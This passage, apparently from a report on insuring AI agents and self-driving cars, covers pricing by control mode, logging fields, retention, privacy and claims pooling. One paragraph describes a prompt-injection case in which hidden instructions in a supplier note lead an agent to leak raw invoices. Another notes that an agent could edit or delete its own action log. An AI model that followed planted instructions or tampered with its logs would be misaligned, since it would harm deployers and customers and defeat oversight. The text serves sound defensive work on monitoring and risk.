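Even a bad car crash involves only a few vehicles, and the car stops afterwards, but a faulty agent can repeat an error until somebody notices. If the refund agent paid ten wrong $900 refunds a minute from Friday evening to Sunday evening, it would lose $25.9 million in 48 hours, about 90 times the yearly loss with careless clerks.

Companies can set a limit on losses where no natural one exists. If software outside the agent's control capped refunds at $50,000 a day, the same fault would cost at most $150,000, because 48 hours starting on a Friday evening span three calendar days. The insurer should price that cap explicitly and check that the agent can't change it. A cap on payments doesn't limit losses from exposed private data, because the company can't take back an email once someone has read it. For those losses, the insurer has to rely on the policy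 limit.

Agents also lack a shared claims history. Car insurers can start from decades of human driving, whereas Claims Journal reports that there is relatively little historical claims data on losses from AI. Insurers can instead compare an agent with the deployer's own staff. For example, a shop that has issued refunds by hand for years can count how often its clerks paid the wrong amount. The agent's error rate divided by the clerks' rate then serves the same purpose as a car's rate ratio. Companies probably look harder for a new agent's mistakes, so a fair comparison requires rechecking a random sample of refunds from both.

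Ordinary errors are quicker to measure for an agent than for a car. In the earlier example, cars needed 541 million engaged miles to reach the usual standard of 1,082 claims. The refund agent makes 1 error in every 200 large refunds, so it reaches 1,082 errors after about 216,000 of them, which takes a little over two years. But rare disasters are as hard to price for agents as for cars.

The most serious difference from driving is deliberate attack, since roadworks are not designed to fool a particular driver. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into the report before asking permission to send it. The recipient and file name look right, so a reviewer who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse.

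An attacker looks for the errors that reviewers miss, so a catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes will overstate how many attacks reviewers catch. The *Singapore Consensus* describes work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Independent testers also found potential weaknesses in Doctronic's system under adversarial use, although Utah's AI office judged that the system's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

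Software may do better than people against disguised requests. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from, and blocking the actions it flagged cut the share of unsafe actions that one agent completed from 43.3% to 5.0%. The second model in Anthropic's auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped without any attacker, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

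The premium needs a separate term for attacks, equal to the expected number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average loss from each success. If clerks stopped only 30% of 50 disguised requests for $900 refunds, the large-refund loss would rise by $31,500. Small refunds are an easier target because no one checks them. If an attacker learned the threshold and sent 5,000 false claims of $40, the shop would lose $200,000 on a category that the formula priced at $18,000. A limit on refunds per customer and per day would protect that category better than human review.

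## What a deployer needs to log

An underwriter can give credit for human review, or charge for abrupt handoffs, only if the deployer recorded them as they happened. Many companies log failures carefully but barely log routine use. Logs of routine use matter more for pricing, because a loss rate is claims divided by use, and the insurer learns about claims anyway.

### Fields and what they price

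An insurer needs the minimum set in the table to calculate a premium by mode. The fuller set helps it correct the estimates and notice a change in risk before claims arrive.

| Field | What it feeds | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in each mode by road type, or consequential actions in each mode by size | Exposure | Minimum |
| Each change of control: time, direction, who started it, reason | Number of handoffs of each type | Minimum |
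| Each warning and the first human action, with times | Type of handoff and start of the handoff window | Minimum |
| Software, model and settings version | Which past claims count as evidence, and how many customers share a fault | Minimum |
| Review decision, who or what made it, any change | Exposure in approval mode | Minimum |
| Planted errors and whether reviewers stopped them | Catch rate | Minimum |
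| Losses: time, amount, and the trip or action involved | Claim frequency and severity | Minimum |
| Gaps in the record: start, end, cause | Size of the "unknown" entry | Minimum |
| Speed, weather, light, traffic | Comparison of modes in like conditions | Fuller |
| Attention warnings and the driver's response | Claim rate under supervision | Fuller |
| Time the reviewer spent and what the screen showed | Early sign of a falling catch rate | Fuller |
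| Near misses and errors caught, by type | First estimate after an update | Fuller |
| Position and images around a collision | Review of causes | Fuller |

The minimum set takes up little space. If a driver engages the system 600 times a year and each stretch produces four lines of 200 bytes, the log grows by about half a megabyte annually. Carmakers' complaints about the volume of vehicle data apply to camera and sensor records, which pricing by mode doesn't need.

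The warning field should record every stage of an alert. A UK transport department paper from May 2026, listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, describes a collision in which the car alerted the driver in three stages, the first lasting five seconds and the second eight. A log that kept only the last stage would omit those 13 seconds of notice, and an adjuster might conclude that the car had handed over control with almost no warning.

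The log should also record whether the person or the system was acting, because a field labelled "driver" may not show this. Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, a person who activates an automated driving function still counts as the driver while the system steers, so the field could name the same person in manual and automated modes.

For software agents, the settings version matters as much as the model version, because a change to an approval threshold can move thousands of actions into another mode overnight. The deployer should store the exact model identifier that the supplier returns with each request, since the supplier may replace the model without changing the product name. Because two seconds may be enough to review a simple $210 refund, review times are useful mainly for showing whether a reviewer is getting faster on the same kind of case. Deployers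 should also keep an agent's written reasoning, but it is an incomplete record of why the agent acted.

### A crash and a refund as logs

In this invented crash, a car with a Level 3 system is on a motorway in the evening.

| Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 17:31:02.0 | Trip starts | Driver steering, town, software 8.2 |
| 17:38:40.4 | Driver switches system on | Motorway, 100 km/h, dark, dry |
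| 17:52:10.3 | Car requests takeover | Unplanned event (roadworks), sound and light |
| 17:52:14.9 | Driver acts | Brake pedal, hands on wheel |
| 17:52:15.1 | System switches off | Because of driver's braking |
| 17:52:21.6 | Collision | Front, 50 km/h, airbag inflates |
| 17:52:22.0 | Trip summary | 4.0 miles manual, 14.0 automated, 0.2 in handoff |

The adjuster reads the log back from the collision to the last change of control. The system had been off for 6.5 seconds, so the driver was driving at impact. But under the rule recommended earlier, a handoff lasts from the takeover request until 30 seconds after the switch-off, so the adjuster classes the loss as a requested handoff. With a five-second window, it would have been classed as manual driving.

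The interval between the driver's first action and the switch-off, 0.2 seconds here, is also worth checking. An interval of three seconds would suggest that the car had resisted the driver, which would strengthen a claim against the maker. NAMIC's draft questions for investigators cover this by including whether the vehicle records attempted as well as completed takeovers. They also include whether the system had told the occupant its limits, which investigators cannot determine from a log of this kind.

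The second log comes from the refund agent. Its owner had told the insurer that a clerk approves every refund above $200.

| Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 13:48:10.0 | Supervisor changes a setting | Approval threshold rises from $200 to $1,000 |
| 14:02:05.2 | Agent proposes refund 7731 | $940 |
| 14:02:05.3 | Approval tool returns "approved" | By standing rule, no person involved |
| 14:02:05.9 | Agent pays refund 7731 | $940 leaves the account |
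| 14:06:30.0 | Agent passes case to clerk 22 | Delivery question, note shows refund paid |
| Nine days later | Clerk 22 finds the error | Order cost $94, overpayment $846 |

The adjuster dates the loss to when the payment was made, not when the loss was discovered, and then checks who released the payment. A rule generated the word "approved" and no person released the payment, so the mode was unattended. The handoff to clerk 22 doesn't affect the mode because it happened after the money had gone.

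This log matters for more than one $846 claim. On the earlier figures, a large refund costs 90 cents in expected losses when careful clerks review it and $4.50 when nobody does. The shop issues about 274 large refunds a day. If all of them were under $1,000, the new threshold added almost $9,000 in expected losses over nine days, while the owner kept paying the rate for approved refunds.

### What existing rules require

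| Rule | What it records | What pricing still needs |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 (Level 3 lane keeping) | Each activation, takeover request and switch-off, with reason, time and software version | Miles in each mode, speed, place, weather |
| German law, Level 3 | Time and place of changes of control, takeover requests and faults | Miles, reasons, software version |
| German law, driverless cars | Position, speed, weather, software status and times of use on set occasions, including near misses | A complete count of uneventful trips |
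| US crash reporting | Crashes with the system on within the last 30 seconds | Miles, fleet size, near misses |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | A common list of fields, counts by mode |
| ISO/IEC 24970, the standard on AI system logging | Events that a company selects in light of its risks | Routine use, unless the company chooses to count it |

UN Regulation 157 comes closest to the minimum set for handoffs. UNECE requires the recorder to distinguish planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, and to show how the driver switched the system off (by steering, braking, accelerating or using a button). The recorder must also log when the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input. In the sample crash, it would have stored four of the seven lines, enough to classify the claim correctly.

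The UN recorder's times are less useful because it stores whole seconds, accurate to within one second either way. The records show the order of events, but an insurer that wants to ignore takeover requests issued less than a second before the driver's first input can't use them to identify those requests. The regulation also doesn't apply to Level 2 cars, which make up most of the shared-control market.

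These gaps reflect the recorder's purpose. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party agreed in 2022 that the recorder was mainly for monitoring safety and identifying when the system was in control, and that liability was a secondary use. Pricing wasn't among its stated aims.

A broader set of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs records the number), followed in June 2026. It requires a data recorder and continuous monitoring of performance after sale, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). That article says the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, which fits the six months' notice that UN vehicle regulations normally need. Monitoring could produce the mileage data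 that insurers lack, but it is meant for regulators, and insurers would still have to ask the makers for the data.

The new recorder will help more with reviews of causes. A correction to the draft, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, made images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. In the sample crash, if the collision was the trigger, the images would start at 17:52:14.6, just before the driver braked, and miss most of the 4.6 seconds in which the driver was responding to the request. TRL, a British transport research company, describes how hard it is to define a dataset that covers near misses, and the UN group was still clarifying the concept in March.

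Ordinary cars have a different device, the event data recorder. UN rules for it cover the moments just before and during a crash (EUR-Lex). The carmakers' and suppliers' associations have proposed that it should keep drowsiness warnings from the 600 seconds before a collision and driver-assistance monitoring warnings from the last 240 seconds (GlobalAutoRegs). If regulators adopt the proposal, insurers could see whether a supervising driver had ignored warnings. But they would have this data only for cars that crashed, so they couldn't tell how common ignored warnings are among drivers who don't crash.

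US crash reporting has the same gap, because NHTSA doesn't collect mileage. In their June 2026 letter, published by Markey's office, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked the agency to collect miles, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, which together would supply most of the exposure data an underwriter needs. They also complained that Tesla is the only reporting company that regularly redacts details of its crashes. Those redactions prevent outsiders from sorting the crashes by software version or conditions.

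The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Makers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law now in force, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them (news list in ERTICO, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

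Even then, the Act won't require the logs this method needs. It leaves cars to vehicle law, and it doesn't list customer refunds among high-risk uses. It specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. That list is a good model for an approval log because it includes the reviewer. Two companies running other high-risk systems could both comply and still keep logs that an insurer can't compare.

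ISO/IEC 24970, released as a draft in 2025, should make log formats more alike. It sets common requirements and an information model for event records, for use with a company's risk management. A company that judges routine refunds to be low-risk could probably meet the standard without recording how many it makes. The insurer would then know about the errors but not the total number of refunds, so it couldn't calculate an error rate. An underwriter can use the standard's format but should write the minimum fields into the policy.

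### How logs fail, and how to test them

One refund can pass through the agent, an approval tool and a payment processor, each with its own clock. If the approval tool's clock runs three seconds fast, a properly approved payment can appear to have gone out before it was approved, and the adjuster will class it as unattended. Giving each action an ID that all the systems share, and numbering its steps, preserves the order even when the clocks differ. The deployer can send a test action through every system each month and compare the recorded times. For a car, the insurer can compare the recorder's time with a phone app's at an event both detect, such as a hard stop.

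**Severe incidents can destroy records.** UNECE requires the Level 3 recorder to remain readable after the car loses its main power supply and after an impact as severe as those in its standard crash tests. Those tests run at 50 to 56 km/h, but the regulation allows the system to operate at up to 130 km/h. The SU7 hit a barrier at about 97 km/h, with about three times the kinetic energy it would have had at 56 km/h. As of February 2026, the UN's recorder group had not decided whether storage must resist fire, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

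The insurer can check whether large claims are more likely to lack logs by matching every claim to its log and comparing the missing share by claim size. Suppose 8 of 400 small claims have no log, which is 2%, and 6 of 20 large ones have none, which is 30%. The overall figure of 3.3% would hide the difference. Sending each change of control to a server as it happens, instead of at the end of the trip, would prevent many of these losses. The deployer can test this by cutting the power on a test car during a trip and seeing whether the last event arrived.

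**Uneventful use goes unlogged.** If an insurer has 10 claims from 4 million logged miles with the system engaged, the claim rate is 2.5 per million miles. If another million engaged miles were never logged, the true rate is 2.0 and customers are paying too much. Missing manual miles inflate the claim rate for manual driving, which makes the system look safer by comparison.

An outside count can reveal missing records. The logged miles in all modes should add up to the change in the car's odometer, and the refunds in the agent's log should match the payment processor's statement. If the odometer rose by 1,000 miles and the log contains 940, the other 60 have no recorded mode. The insurer can bill them at the higher of the customer's two rates, so that nobody gains by losing records. It should make an exception for gaps that the carmaker caused, because the owner can't prevent those.

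An agent with permission to manage files may be able to edit or delete the log of its own actions, by accident or while clearing space. The deployer should keep the log in storage that accepts new records but allows no changes, under an account the agent can't use. Each record can also contain a hash, a short code calculated from the previous record, so that a later edit to one record creates a mismatch with the next. Hashes don't reveal that the newest records have been deleted, so the deployer should also send the insurer a daily count of records.

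A deployer can test whether its log resists tampering by having someone log in with the agent's own permissions and try to change a record, then remove a line from a copy of the log and run the check to see if it detects the gap. For cars, UNECE requires the maker to secure the recorder against manipulation. This protects the records from owners and thieves but not from the maker, which may be the other party in a dispute. A copy that reaches the insurer before anyone knows there will be a claim is therefore better evidence than one the maker supplies afterwards.

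Logs can also be complete but misleading. If an approval tool records "approved" when a request times out, the log will show that a reviewer who never looks has approved every request. A planted error will expose this if nobody opens the request and the log still marks it approved.

### Retention

According to a footnote in UN Regulation 157, 2,500 time-stamped entries cover about six months of use, or roughly seven stretches a day with the system engaged. The driver with 600 stretches a year would take about two years to fill 2,500 entries. When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest entries first. If a car goes back on the road after a minor crash, new entries can therefore overwrite the record of the crash before anyone makes a claim, so the adjuster should copy the log when the crash is first reported.

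German law requires logs from Level 3 cars to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in a crash. Claims can take longer than that, and the Benavides case reached a jury more than six years after the crash. In Britain, an injured adult normally has three years to sue, but a child's three years start at 18, so a crash that injures a ten-year-old can lead to a claim up to 11 years later.

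Keeping every detail for 11 years would be excessive. Deployers should keep monthly totals by mode, road type and version for as long as claims from that period remain open, because the insurer has to divide late claims by the miles driven in the year they arose. Where the law permits, they should keep logs from around any detected collision until the legal time limit expires. They can delete the remaining handoff records after about a year, once the insurer has counted them. If a crash is discovered after that, the insurer will have to classify it as unknown.

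Agents need longer retention for ordinary records because a wrong payment, unlike a crash that sets off an airbag, gives no immediate signal. An audit may find the error a year later, after logs kept only for the AI Act's six-month minimum have been deleted. The deployer should keep a log entry for each consequential action until the time limit for claims under its contracts has passed.

### Privacy

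The logs that would best explain a crash are also the most intrusive. When Germany was drafting its law on driverless cars, the data protection officers' association BvD (2021) objected that the list of occasions for storing data was open-ended. BvD feared that makers could record continuously and build profiles of owners' movements, so it asked for a closed list. An insurer that wants data from uneventful miles seems to be asking for this kind of continuous recording.

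A car can log miles by road type without sending the insurer a record of where the customer went. It can match its position to a road type on board, add the distance to a monthly total and discard the position, so that the insurer receives only a figure such as "310 motorway miles engaged". Nobody can later reweight those miles by a finer category, such as junctions or fog, unless the car was already counting it, so the insurer should agree the categories with the maker before collection starts.

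Consent is easier when owners control the data. The German law (Bundesrat, 2021) requires makers of driverless cars to let the keeper store the data, explain the privacy settings in plain language, and offer choices about storage and transmission. In the US, NAMIC (2025) found no clear legal framework for who owns or can access automated vehicle data. US insurers should therefore name the fields, the purpose and the deletion date in the policy, and get the customer's permission for each use.

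EU rules on crash recorders, published on EUR-Lex, provide for anonymised data, and UN Regulation 157 allows national law to strip dates and times from records downloaded along with crash data. The download then shows only how many seconds before the crash each event occurred. An adjuster can still tell which mode the car was in, but can't match the record to the right car or to another vehicle's camera footage. During the download, the adjuster should therefore document which car the file came from.

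Agent logs can contain customers' names, messages and bank details, so a log kept to price the risk of data leaks could itself leak customer data. The log should record only a case number, and the contents should stay in the original system. Recording how long each clerk took is also a form of performance monitoring, and in Germany a works council has a say over technology that can monitor staff. The insurer needs the catch rate for the team as a whole, so the deployer can replace clerks' names with codes and report only group results.

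### Pooling data between insurers

No single insurer will soon have enough claims to price most AI systems. An insurer with 9,000 cars, each driving 6,000 miles a year with the system engaged, would see 108 claims a year at 2 claims per million miles. It would need about ten years to reach the usual standard of 1,082 claims. Ten such insurers pooling their claims would get there in about one year, and the software would change less in that time. The industry knows how to do this, since the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) already pools claims by equipment for most US private cars, but nothing comparable exists for AI agents.

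A pool would also find shared faults sooner. Suppose ten insurers each expect 4 claims a month from a new software version, and each sees 7. Any one of them could dismiss that, because 7 or more claims would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Together they would have 70 claims where they expected 40, and chance would produce that many less than once in 10,000 months.

The pool works only if its members count the same things. Since attribution windows differ, members should submit the number of seconds between the last change of control and the loss, so the pool can apply one rule to every claim. APCIA wants consistent names for driving systems and their components, which a pool would need from the start. Each member should also report what share of its claims had no log, because a careless member's missing logs will otherwise distort everyone's rates.

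Competition law limits what insurers can share. Sharing exposure and claims data is much safer than sharing prices or planned rate changes, and an independent body should combine the data. Privacy also limits sharing. If only two companies use an agent, a pooled figure for it would reveal each company's losses to the other. To avoid this, the pool can merge small groups until each contains at least five deployers.

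The harder obstacle is commercial, because an insurer such as Lemonade, which collects mileage by driving mode from thousands of Teslas, gains less from pooling data than a competitor that has none. A workable rule would give each member detailed data in proportion to what it contributes, but send early warnings about faulty versions to everyone, because a fault that one insurer spots late can still injure the others' customers.
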